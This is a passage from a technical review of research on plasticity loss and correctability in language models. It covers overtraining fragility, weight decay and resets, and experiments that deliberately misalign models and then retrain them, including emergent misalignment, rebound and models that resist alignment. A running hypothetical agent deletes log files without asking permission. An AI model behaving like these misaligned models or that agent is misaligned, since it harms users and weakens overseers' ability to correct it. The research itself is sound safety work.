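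The metrics were just as inconsistent on the constant mixture. Dormant units and collapsed heads accumulated as the models lost plasticity, but lazy heads increased only in the 27M model, and the weights were already growing while learning was still improving. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that no single metric accounts for the decline. They did not measure feature rank, curvature or any gradient-based metric, so the metrics that did best in small networks remain untested in this setting.

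### Models that learn but break more easily

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied larger models that others had already trained. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on about 180,000 instructions paired with good responses. They tried seven learning rates for each checkpoint and kept the best result.

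The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but worse afterward. It then scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. This was level with a checkpoint that had half as much training. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in OLMo models with seven billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

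Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that both results agree with their law, which gives 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller size and 9 trillion for the larger. The agreement is weak evidence because the prediction interval is wide and the two teams measured different things. The Vietnamese probe tests only how fast a model learns, while a score after fine-tuning also depends on how much earlier ability the model has kept.

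Springer and colleagues attribute their result mainly to damage to the model's existing abilities. In a controlled experiment, they trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. Under the same amount of noise, models trained for longer lost more of their ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed the growing fragility, but beyond some point, further pretraining made the modified model worse.

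In a simple two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first, further training can provably lower the loss without noise while raising the loss with noise. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also adds a direction in which noise raises the loss by cσ, where c depends on the noise and the size of the network. If c is 0.1, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1, and noise adds back 0.1. Learning a later feature of strength 0.05 lowers the loss by only 0.0025, and noise adds back 0.005, so the loss with noise rises overall.

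The controlled experiments partly separate an inability to learn from damage done while learning. When the researchers chose the best learning rate for each model, longer pretraining eventually worsened results on the new task in only two of six cases, but worsened predictions on general web text in four. When they taught OLMo-1B to handle images, longer pretraining did not reduce its score on image tasks but increased the losses on text benchmarks.

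Training would damage the agent that deletes log files if it taught the agent to ask but made it worse at other things, possibly including other safety-relevant behaviour. Developers can limit the damage with a lower learning rate, but the smaller steps may not fully teach the correction. A fragile model can therefore be hard to correct even if gradient training works well on it.

A plasticity metric might miss this fragility, although curvature captures part of it. If the loss is quadratic, the average increase in loss from random noise is proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This approximation works for small changes to the weights, but for changes as large as those in fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues found that the actual loss was substantially higher than the Hessian implied. Adding noise to a copy of the model and measuring the effect is more direct and requires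 only forward passes.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) applies a test of this kind to checkpoints of five language models and reports that sensitivity grew during pretraining. It attributes the growth to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate over time. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only where the curvature is below 2/η, so lowering η lets the model settle in more sharply curved regions. A falling learning rate cannot explain the decline in the Vietnamese probes, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up in each task, so the two problems may well have different causes.

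Fragility might also make corrections less repeatable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tests how much a small disturbance during training changes the resulting network. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in small vision models, but not consistently in language models, where it sometimes made fine-tuning less stable.

### Stronger weight decay

If growing weights contribute to plasticity loss, stronger weight decay during pretraining might reduce it. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on various tasks. The usual weight decay setting is 0.1, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also used.

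The clearest example is an OLMo-2 model with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens. Its pretraining loss was 2.6088 with the usual weight decay, 2.6208 with a weight decay of 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. But after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, both models with stronger weight decay did noticeably better than the one with the usual setting, and the one with 0.3 did best. A developer who chose the model with the lowest pretraining loss would have picked the one that adapted worst. Stronger weight decay did reduce average accuracy on five general benchmarks before fine-tuning, from 61% with the usual setting to 60% with 0.3 and 56% with 1.0.

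Han and colleagues changed only the weight decay between these models, so weight decay caused the improvement. It is less clear whether the models learned faster, because the team measured plasticity by the score after fine-tuning, which also reflects any head start. The team's own explanation is consistent with a head start. Stronger weight decay produced internal representations from which a simple classifier could identify topic and sentiment more accurately, so the models may have had less to learn during fine-tuning.

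The measurements also make rank harder to use as a warning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens attention heads attend to, and the models with lower rank adapted better. This rank is of weights rather than features, but the result shows that a falling rank can accompany an improvement. The models that adapted best also sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning, so a correction might not last as long in them.

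### Narrow training and the final layer

An agent in use would probably train on a narrower range of text than these models did. Ren, Deng and colleagues reported two tests of narrow training in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (September 2026). In the first, they fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on maths problems in Chinese, then on Python programming, then on question answering in French, with 20 passes through each dataset. The later tasks became only slightly harder to learn, and the effect was difficult to see in the training loss. But the entropy of the model's next-token predictions differed clearly from that of a model that learned the later tasks directly. Changes in the predictions may therefore show up before slower learning does.

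Second, they trained models on about 100 million tokens from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. This was a fiftieth of the data used in a single Vietnamese probe, yet later checkpoints learned maths, programming and general question answering progressively more slowly. They showed no comparable decline on new PubMed text. Part of the measured slowdown may be due to forgetting, because the team, like Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, used the area under the loss curve. A model that has forgotten some maths starts with a higher loss, which increases the area even if the model improves as fast as before. This problem does not apply to the language experiment, because its models had not learned any Vietnamese that they could forget.

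Ren and colleagues trace much of the problem to the readout, the final layer that turns the model's internal activations into a score for each possible token. During training, the error signal has to pass back through the readout to reach the layers below. They measure how much of it gets through with

R = average of ‖wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

Here w is the readout's weight matrix and g is the error in the predicted probabilities. Suppose the only possible tokens are "ask" and "delete", the model gives each a probability of one half, and the right answer is "ask". Then g is (0.5, −0.5). If the readout's weights are (1, 0) for "ask" and (0, 1) for "delete", R is 1. If training turns the weights for "delete" to (0.8, 0.6), the two tokens become harder to tell apart and R falls to 0.2. Both tokens' weights still have length 1, so the weight norm has not changed.

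During the PubMed training, R fell on the three other tasks but not on PubMed text. Restoring the original readout recovered some of the lost learning speed, and it helped most where R had fallen most (a Spearman correlation of 0.83, or 0.73 on the three other tasks alone). This supports the diagnosis but does not quite test R as a warning, because it relates R to the benefit of one repair, not to how well each checkpoint learns. Restoring the old readout might also bring back forgotten knowledge. R fell similarly in a broader test with 300 million tokens of mixed text, but how far and how fast it fell varied so much between models and learning rates that a single alarm threshold seems unlikely to work.

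R depends on the labels, so developers could calculate it on corrective examples, and it requires only a forward pass. In the PubMed training, R was almost the same with no weight decay as with the usual amount. This does not contradict Han and colleagues, who compared much stronger weight decay settings over far longer training.

### Larger models and shorter corrections

The fitted law predicts an onset at about 80 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion parameters, but this estimate deserves little trust because such a model is more than 300 times the size of the largest one tested. More usefully, the law implies that small models with very long training are more likely than the largest models to have passed the turning point, if the law holds. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it predicts an onset at about 10 trillion tokens, and Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion. Passing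 the turning point may not matter much at first, because the 27M model declined slowly.

The PubMed result suggests that the range of the data may matter as much as the amount. An agent that trains for months on one company's server logs is more like a model trained only on biomedical papers than one that cycles through eight languages. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning for the later training, though many agents would probably learn that way.

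The Vietnamese probe is also a poor model of a correction because it is much longer. A thousand corrective examples of 500 tokens each contain half a million tokens, the same amount as one of the probe's 9,537 steps. After the initial reading, the researchers took no other until step 95, when the copy had seen about 50 million tokens. If the loss were 50% higher than normal until then and normal afterwards, the area under the curve might rise by only about 1%. A model could therefore have become much slower to respond to a short correction while its probe result barely changed. The probe result could also worsen because of a small slowdown late in the probe, which would have no bearing on a correction that ends after a few steps.

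A new language also requires a model to learn thousands of words and a grammar, while an agent that already knows what asking for permission means may only need to ask more often.

Han and colleagues ran the only experiment covered here that used roughly as much data as a correction would. They fine-tuned their models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then scored the responses to 100 harmful requests. They report that stronger weight decay during pretraining also improved these results. But they compared models with different pretraining settings, not earlier and later checkpoints of one model, and the fine-tuning did not have to remove an existing bad behavior.

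## Experiments that misalign and then retrain language models

To measure the response to correction directly, researchers need a model that already behaves badly. They usually make one by fine-tuning a well-behaved model on harmful answers. They then fine-tune it again on good answers and test how much of the harmful behaviour remains, and some repeat the cycle. This is much closer to a real correction than a Vietnamese probe is, although these models learned their bad behaviour from only a few thousand examples.

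### Quick recoveries

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Like the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained, it then misbehaved on topics far removed from programming, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. The team next trained it on correct code for 35 steps of four examples each, and the share of misaligned answers to 44 test prompts fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Training it on correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, lowered the share to 0.5%.

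The recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on correct code. So unrelated good examples removed the broad misbehaviour more fully than the original habit of writing insecure code. If the same held for the agent that deletes log files, training it on good medical advice might improve its general conduct without stopping the deletions. The team warns that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

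The same paper offers a different kind of warning signal from the plasticity metrics. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on text by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

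When the team mixed correct and incorrect training data, this feature became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. Developers could therefore use the feature to learn early that a model needs correcting, but the team did not test whether a model in which the feature is more active needs more retraining.

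*An Emergent Mirage* describes an even faster recovery. The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and 6,000 questions about money, each with a safe and a risky answer. The model trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and a separate run used the opposite order. Training changed only the LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The researchers asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers. Training on 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misaligned answers, and the model then stayed aligned even when it trained on risky advice again.

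The realigned model no longer responded to training meant to misalign it, which resembles a loss of plasticity, though one that benefits its developers. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. According to the paper's abstract, the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but the detailed results mostly concern the renewed misalignment, and the paper does not report how many examples realignment took after the matching.

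The paper does not explain how length produced the effect. One possibility is that 40 long answers contain more text to learn from than 40 short ones. The difference in answer length made a model look unresponsive when it was not, and anyone comparing how two checkpoints respond to correction would have to rule out the same mistake.

### Five rounds of misalignment and realignment

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that repeated retraining makes a model harder to correct. The researchers put the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. In each round, the model first trained on 390 harmful questions, with an unsafe answer marked as preferred and a refusal marked as rejected. It then trained on 950 examples from safe-rlhf, a public safety dataset, with the safe answers marked as preferred. Each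 phase went through its data five times, and the researchers merged the resulting adapter into the model before starting the next phase.

The team trained the model with ORPO, which teaches it to imitate the preferred answer and to favour it over the rejected one. They then asked the model 1,900 unsafe questions and had three judge models vote on each answer. On a sample of 200 answers, the verdicts agreed with human labels 84% of the time. The original model gave unsafe answers to 35% of the questions, and a single misalignment phase raised this to about 75%.

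Realignment with safe-rlhf worked well at first but left more unsafe answers in later rounds. Misalignment also became less effective. The paper shows these trends in a chart without giving the values in its text. It does give some values for hh-rlhf, a smaller dataset of 500 examples, which worked much worse. The first realignment with it reduced unsafe answers from 74% to 63%, undoing little more than a quarter of the damage. After that, neither kind of training changed the model much, and its rate of unsafe answers settled at about 77%.

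Loss of plasticity would weaken responses in both directions, as happened here. But Llama trained on only about 33,500 examples, counting repeats, in the five rounds with safe-rlhf, or roughly 10 million tokens if an example averages 300. The smallest models in the Vietnamese experiment trained on about 30 billion tokens before their learning began to deteriorate. If Llama did lose plasticity, the repeated reversals are a more likely cause than the amount of training.

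Familiarity with the data could also explain the pattern. By the fifth round, the model had gone through the same 950 safety examples 20 times. If it still remembered them, it had little left to learn from them, even though many of its answers to new questions were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues also tried realigning the model on the 390 misalignment questions with the preferences swapped. This worked best, but the same trends appeared. They could have trained the model on unseen safety examples or an unrelated task after each round to separate lost plasticity from familiarity.

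In single-round tests, Zhang and colleagues realigned Llama best with DPO, not ORPO. DPO trains only on the comparison between two answers, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. ORPO also trains the model to imitate particular words, which they suggest makes it copy surface features of the safety data. However, DPO often made the model less capable, and its advantage disappeared for models misaligned with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

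Some corrections made the models worse. Gemma 2, another open model, originally gave unsafe answers to only 2% of the questions, and most attempts to misalign it failed. When the researchers "realigned" it after a failed attack, three of the six methods made it give unsafe answers more often. LoRA training on hh-rlhf reduced Llama's average score on four general benchmarks from 77.5 to 55.8, which the researchers attribute to damage to its ability to follow instructions.

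### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that more training on a behaviour made the model relearn it faster later, even after other training had apparently removed it. They call this the rehearsal priming effect, and it seems to contradict the five-round result.

The researchers used base models without separate safety training so that earlier alignment would not affect the results. The main safety tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. After brief training in following instructions, each model trained on safe answers to harmful questions, then on unsafe answers, then on safe ones again, with 8,192 examples available in each stage. The researchers varied the length of the first stage of safe training. They started the third stage from a checkpoint where the share of safe answers had returned to within half a percentage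 point of its original value. All the models therefore began the third stage with nearly the same behaviour, but those with a longer first stage became safe again faster.

The same happened with models trained to write positive or negative film reviews, and with models whose first stage of training taught misaligned behaviour. Training on good advice removed the misaligned behaviour within a few steps, but the model relearned it faster if the first exposure had been longer. So a memory that makes a correction easier to repeat can also make a corrected fault easier to bring back.

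To explain these results, Huang and colleagues describe each training step as the sum of two forces. The driving force comes from the data and pushes the model towards the kind of answer the data contain. The rebound force comes from the model's current answers and pushes against whatever it now does most. In the simplest case, a model gives a one-token answer and a training step changes each answer's score independently. The change in S, the probability of an acceptable answer, is then approximately

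ΔS = η S(1 − S) × [Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) − S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²]

Here η is the learning rate and pᵢ is how often answer i appears in the training data. The model's probability of giving answer i is aᵢ when its answer is acceptable and bᵢ when it is not. The first sum is the driving force, and the other two terms make up the rebound force.

Suppose the log-file agent asks before deleting 90% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise picks equally among four bad responses. Then Σaᵢ² is 1, Σbᵢ² is 0.25, and the rebound force is −0.875. If the agent instead splits those requests equally among ten wordings, Σaᵢ² falls to 0.1 and the force is −0.065. If the agent then trains on unrelated material that contains none of these responses, the driving force is zero, and the correction wears off about 13 times as fast with one wording as with ten, because each training step lowers an answer's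 score in proportion to how often the model gives it.

An experiment with four sets of safe answers agrees with this prediction. The narrowest set used the same refusal for every question, and the most varied one rewrote the answers in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets were less safe to begin with. When compared with equally safe models, they also lost safety faster in later training, even when that training consisted of ordinary instructions. An agent that keeps learning would get a lot of this ordinary training, so a correction made with a thousand copies of one sentence might not last long.

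Priming acts by changing the driving force. Suppose the corrective data always use one particular refusal, which at first makes up a tenth of the model's acceptable answers and none of its unacceptable ones, so the driving force is 0.1. If earlier training raised that share to a half, the driving force is 0.5, even after later training has returned the overall probability of an acceptable answer to its original value. A safety test that only counts acceptable answers would not detect the difference.

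The factor S(1 − S) complicates measuring correctability by behaviour. If the model has only one good answer and one bad answer to choose from, and the data contain only the good one, a training step raises S more than 12 times as much when S is 50% as when it is 1%. An agent that almost never asks will therefore seem slow to correct at first, even if it is highly plastic. Its training loss can still fall quickly during this time, because raising S from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising it from 50% to 51% lowers the loss by only 0.02.

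The full theory drops the assumption of independent scores and uses the eNTK, the table on which one of the proposed plasticity metrics is based. The theory assumes that the eNTK's structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, but loss of plasticity might well be a change in that structure. Huang and colleagues also regard the eNTK as intractable to measure in models of this size, so their experiments test the theory's predictions without measuring the forces directly.

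### The pull towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer an older explanation for the rebound. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They attribute this to the relative sizes of the datasets. A model's loss on a text corresponds to how well the model could compress it, and a model with limited capacity does best overall by favouring the largest dataset. In their theorem, adding a small amount of new data worsens compression of each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs in series, where the softer spring stretches more.

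The theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, but real fine-tuning comes last, when the model no longer sees the earlier data. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. The experiments are therefore more useful evidence.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, collected answers from each version, and trained the versions on each other's answers. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when a later version was trained on an earlier version's answers than the other way round. With Llama-2-7B and a dataset of general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.159 going back one stage and 0.202 going forward. Some differences were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, so the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

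Another experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but declined faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The same pattern appeared with film reviews. The initial drop was also faster in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in more heavily pretrained checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model, across 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The TinyLlama result fits with Springer and colleagues' finding that overtrained models are more fragile.

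Elasticity makes a model harder to correct because corrections do not last. It differs from loss of plasticity, since a model that reverts to its earlier behaviour is changing easily. It also suggests that the direction of a correction matters. Removing a recently learned habit may be easy because the model is returning to familiar behaviour, while teaching it caution that it never learned in pretraining may be harder.

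Huang and colleagues show that retraining does not fully return a model to its original state. They took Gemma-2-2B checkpoints whose behaviour was back to its original level and measured how probable the model found the first-stage training text. In one run with safe answers, the typical probability of a token was 25% in the original model (an average log-probability of −1.376), 32% after a first stage of 128 steps (−1.152) and 35% after one of 1,024 steps (−1.041). The pattern was similar in the other runs and for film reviews, but less regular for misaligned advice. A pull towards pretraining cannot by itself explain why the first-stage text remains more probable, or why this effect grows with the length of the first stage.

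### A small test of path dependence

If retraining can leave lasting traces, the order of training should matter even when the final settings are the same. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tested this with DPO on Mistral-7B by varying β, which controls how strongly the comparison between preferred and rejected answers affects training. One set of models trained for 200 steps with β at 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Each set had five runs with different random seeds.

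The models that had started at the higher β did worse at the end. On logic questions, the average margin by which they favoured the right answer was −0.12, against +0.29 for the others (p = 0.032). On questions about following a format, it was −1.02 against −0.76 (p = 0.021). They also seemed more inclined to agree with false claims, but that difference was not statistically significant. Pollanen compares the effect to loss of plasticity and concludes that exposure to a high β can do damage that lowering it later does not repair.

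The design does not establish this, because the models that did worse had also trained for twice as long. A comparison with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have shown whether β or the extra training was responsible. The evidence is also weak, because there were only five pairs of runs, with three questions for logic and four for format. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three abilities. The meaning of β is debatable too, since Pollanen treats a higher value as stronger alignment pressure, but in the standard derivation of DPO it also keeps the model closer to its starting point. Most importantly, the questions measured abilities after training, not how well the models responded to a further correction.

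### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues compared how fast models relearned a behaviour from the same starting level, while Zhang and colleagues measured what remained after a fixed amount of retraining. Both could be right about the same model, because earlier exposure might speed up the first few steps while the repeated reversals lower the level at which improvement stops. Ji and colleagues focused mainly on how long the new behaviour lasts. Speed, final level and durability are all part of correctability, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

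The amount of training also varied greatly. The OpenAI team needed only 35 steps to suppress a behaviour that came from one round of narrow training, which is weak evidence about how hard it would be to remove a habit that months of reward have reinforced. Huang and colleagues used very small learning rates to follow the changes closely, and their main comparison involved a single reversal. Zhang and colleagues used ten training phases with repeated passes through small datasets, which gave the model more opportunity to memorise examples and accumulate side effects. But the number of rounds may not fully explain the results, since training on hh-rlhf worked poorly even in the first round.

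The content of the corrective data made a large difference within the same study. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of safe-rlhf to its size and broader coverage (19 categories of harm against 10). Huang and colleagues found that varied answers produced more durable safety. Answer length changed the conclusion of *An Emergent Mirage*. Developers who changed the corrective dataset between two checkpoints could easily mistake the effect of the new data for a change in the model.

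The methods changed different parts of the model. Huang and colleagues trained all the weights. Zhang and colleagues merged each adapter into the model, so every later phase started from altered weights. *An Emergent Mirage* kept the original weights frozen throughout. Removing the adapter would therefore restore the original model exactly, and any loss of plasticity would have to lie in the adapter or in how it interacts with the frozen weights.

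The bad behaviours also differed. Emergent misalignment appears in answers to harmless questions, and the OpenAI results suggest that it is largely controlled by a few features that a small amount of training can turn up or down. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests. *An Emergent Mirage* also used a standard test of such requests but found no strong sign of misalignment, so the quick recovery it reported may not extend to compliance with harmful requests.

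### What the researchers recorded inside the models

None of these studies reports the number of dormant units, feature rank, the weight norm of the whole model or curvature alongside the response to corrective training. What they did record is closer to the content of the model's behaviour than to its ability to learn:

| Study | Quantity recorded | Relation to corrective training |
|---|---|---|
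| Wang and colleagues (OpenAI) | Activity of sparse-autoencoder features | Detected misalignment; not tested as a predictor of how well retraining works |
| *An Emergent Mirage* | Gradient norm; size and direction of changes in the LoRA adapters | Did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour |
| Zhang and colleagues | Words that the intermediate layers lean towards, read with a tool called the logit lens | Compared misalignment methods after one round; not followed through the five rounds |
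| Huang and colleagues | Log-probability of the first-stage text | Generally higher after longer first stages, which also led to faster relearning |
| Ji and colleagues | Training loss | Used to compare forward and backward training |
| Pollanen | Preference margin during training and how much it fluctuated | Compared with abilities, not with a later correction |

*An Emergent Mirage* comes closest to filling the gap because it reports the gradient norm, one of the proposed plasticity metrics. The norm was lower while the model trained on safe answers than while it trained on risky ones. The researchers suggest that the safe answers required weaker updates, but a small gradient can also mean that a model has stopped learning, and they did not divide the norm by the loss to distinguish the two explanations. The safe answers were also longer, which might have lowered the norm because averaging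 over more tokens tends to reduce noise.

They also tracked whether the adapter kept moving in the same direction from one checkpoint to the next. An earlier study had linked a sudden turn to the onset of emergent misalignment. Here, a turn at about step 200 of the first phase did not coincide with a change in behaviour, and later phases had no comparable single turn. The direction swung back and forth more strongly with each phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The increasing swings might reflect the model's training history, but the researchers did not test whether they predicted a weaker response.

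The log-probability that Huang and colleagues measured is the most promising of these signals for predicting how fast a model will relearn something. However, measuring it requires the earlier training text. It also reflects what the model remembers about one behaviour, so it would not reveal a general decline in the ability to learn or help with a correction unlike anything the model has seen.

In the research on plasticity, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* tracked several of the metrics but tested the models on a new language rather than on correction. The toy experiment by Wang, Dorchen and Jin measured correction but not these metrics. So there is no experiment here in which researchers train a language model for a long time on ordinary data, measure its plasticity at several checkpoints, and then give each checkpoint the same corrective training.

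## How resets and milder remedies restore the ability to learn

If an agent stopped learning, its developers would not have to retrain it from scratch. Klein and colleagues count about 50 remedies for lost plasticity, many of which make some of the weights resemble those of a new network. The remedies differ greatly in how much of the network's existing behaviour they destroy.

### Resetting whole layers

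The simplest remedy is to give the last few layers, or the whole network, new random weights. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) did this on a fixed schedule, with no metric to trigger it. In SPR, an agent that plays Atari games, they reset the last of five layers every 20,000 steps. In SAC, which controls simulated robots, they reset the entire network every 200,000 steps. In DrQ, which controls simulated robots from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers.

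All three agents improved with resets. On a scale where random play is 0% and human level is 100%, SPR's typical score over 26 games rose from 38% to 48%. On the robot tasks, SAC's score rose from 501 to 656 and DrQ's from 569 to 762, although SAC's confidence intervals overlap. The resets helped most when the agent made many gradient updates for each new observation, which makes it more likely to overfit its early experience.

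An agent's outputs are arbitrary just after a reset, so its performance drops sharply. On a running task that it had already mastered, a SAC agent returned to its old level within a few thousand steps. On harder tasks, such as hopping, it exceeded its old level. A few thousand bad steps do no harm in a simulator, but an agent that looks after a company's servers could do a lot of damage in that time. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the agent on stored data after each reset before it acts again.

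### Why stored data matter

These agents recover quickly because they keep training on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The reset removes the behaviour from the weights, and the network relearns it from the buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues periodically emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly.

The replay buffer can be useful even if the agent that filled it has failed. The researchers trained a SAC agent with nine updates per step, which left it performing poorly. They then gave its stored experience to a fresh copy, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The old network had been unable to learn from data that were good enough to learn from.

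The store doesn't have to be complete. DrQ kept only the latest 100,000 observations and still benefited from resets, perhaps partly because its first four layers kept what they had learned. But a language model has learned from trillions of tokens. If developers reset all its weights and then trained it on a thousand corrective examples, it would know only what it learned from those examples.

The old network can partly replace stored data. Nikishin and colleagues describe an earlier method that resets an agent completely and trains the new network to imitate the old one. If developers used this method before a correction, the new network would also imitate the behaviour they wanted to remove.

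### Resetting single units

Resetting only the units that contribute little should do less damage. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes ReDo, which checks every unit's dormancy score at regular intervals. If a unit's score is at or below the threshold τ, ReDo redraws its incoming weights from their initial distribution and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

At a threshold of zero, the reset units had output zero on every sampled input, so resetting them doesn't change the network's outputs on those inputs. At a higher threshold, the outputs change slightly. For example, if a unit has an activation of 0.05 and an outgoing weight of 2, the reset removes 0.1 from the input of the next unit. If the outgoing weight were 20, the reset would remove 1, which may matter, but the dormancy score would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on outgoing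 weights.

The new unit can still learn even though its outgoing weights start at zero. Those weights get a gradient whenever the unit is active, so they can change at the next training step. Once they are no longer zero, the error signal also reaches the incoming weights.

On 17 Atari games, agents with ReDo did better than agents with periodic layer resets or weight decay, and they avoided the collapse in performance that otherwise came with more updates per observation. Recycling dormant units seems to have done little harm, since removing them altogether did not affect an agent's performance. But when the researchers recycled random units or the most active ones instead, performance collapsed.

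Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, uses a fuller measure of a unit's usefulness:

utility = |activation − its average| × (sum of absolute outgoing weights) / (sum of absolute incoming weights)

The program keeps a running average of this quantity. At every training step, it replaces a small fraction of the units in each layer, choosing those with the lowest utility. Like ReDo, it redraws a unit's incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a set number of updates, because a unit whose outgoing weights are zero has zero utility and would otherwise be replaced at once.

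Subtracting the average means that a unit with a constant output counts as useless, however large the output. If a unit always outputs 5 and has an outgoing weight of 0.2, the program can remove it and add 1 to the next unit's bias (a constant added to that unit's input) without changing anything downstream. If the output varies between 4 and 6, the same replacement causes an error of up to 0.2.

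A network trained with continual backpropagation was more accurate on the 5,000th two-class ImageNet task than on the first. But the method replaces units at a fixed rate, whether or not any are idle. With 2,000 units in a layer and a replacement rate of 0.0001, it replaces one unit every five examples. Over the 60,000 images of one shuffled-digit task, it makes 12,000 replacements per layer, six times the number of units.

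Self-normalized resets, from Farias and Jozefiak, instead compare each unit with its own past. The program records how many examples pass between a unit's activations, and resets the unit when its current gap is longer than all but a small fraction η of its usual gaps. If η is 1% and activations are independent, a unit that normally fires on half of all inputs would be reset after about seven examples without firing, and one that normally fires on 1% of inputs after about 460. A single threshold for the whole network would reset either the second unit too early or the first too late. Farias and Jozefiak prove that the error of the best single threshold can be arbitrarily larger than that of their rule.

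They also prove that when a single ReLU unit faces tasks chosen with knowledge of its starting weights, its average excess loss does not shrink to zero under gradient descent, even with weight decay, but does if an idealised detector triggers resets. In their experiments on four standard benchmarks, self-normalized resets consistently did better than the other remedies.

The ImageNet and shuffled-digit sequences never return to an old task, so they can measure how much plasticity unit resets restore, but not whether the resets also remove abilities learned earlier.

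### Changing every weight a little

Shrink-and-perturb, which *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) introduced, moves the whole network part of the way back to a fresh start. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) gives the rule as

new weights = λ × current weights + γ × fresh random weights

where λ and γ lie between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, a weight of 2.0 paired with a fresh value of 0.5 becomes 0.8 + 0.05, or 0.85. Setting λ to 0 and γ to 1 would be a full reset.

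Shrinking a ReLU network's weights lowers its confidence but largely preserves its preferences. In a three-layer network without biases, multiplying all the weights by 0.4 multiplies the outputs by 0.4³, or 0.064. If the network scored "delete" 5 points above "ask", the gap shrinks to 0.32 points, and the probability of "delete" falls from 99.3% to 58%. The loss on familiar examples rises, so they again produce gradients comparable in size to those from new examples. Old and new data then influence later training more equally, provided that the developers still have the old data.

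The random part is necessary too. In a network without biases, shrinking cannot revive a dead ReLU unit, because a negative input multiplied by 0.4 is still negative. Dohare and colleagues used a gradual version, with weight decay and a little noise at every step. On the shuffled digits, it almost eliminated plasticity loss, while weight decay alone only reduced it. But too much noise made plasticity loss much worse. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) also found that shrink-and-perturb often failed at low learning rates, which developers tend to choose for fine-tuning to protect existing abilities.

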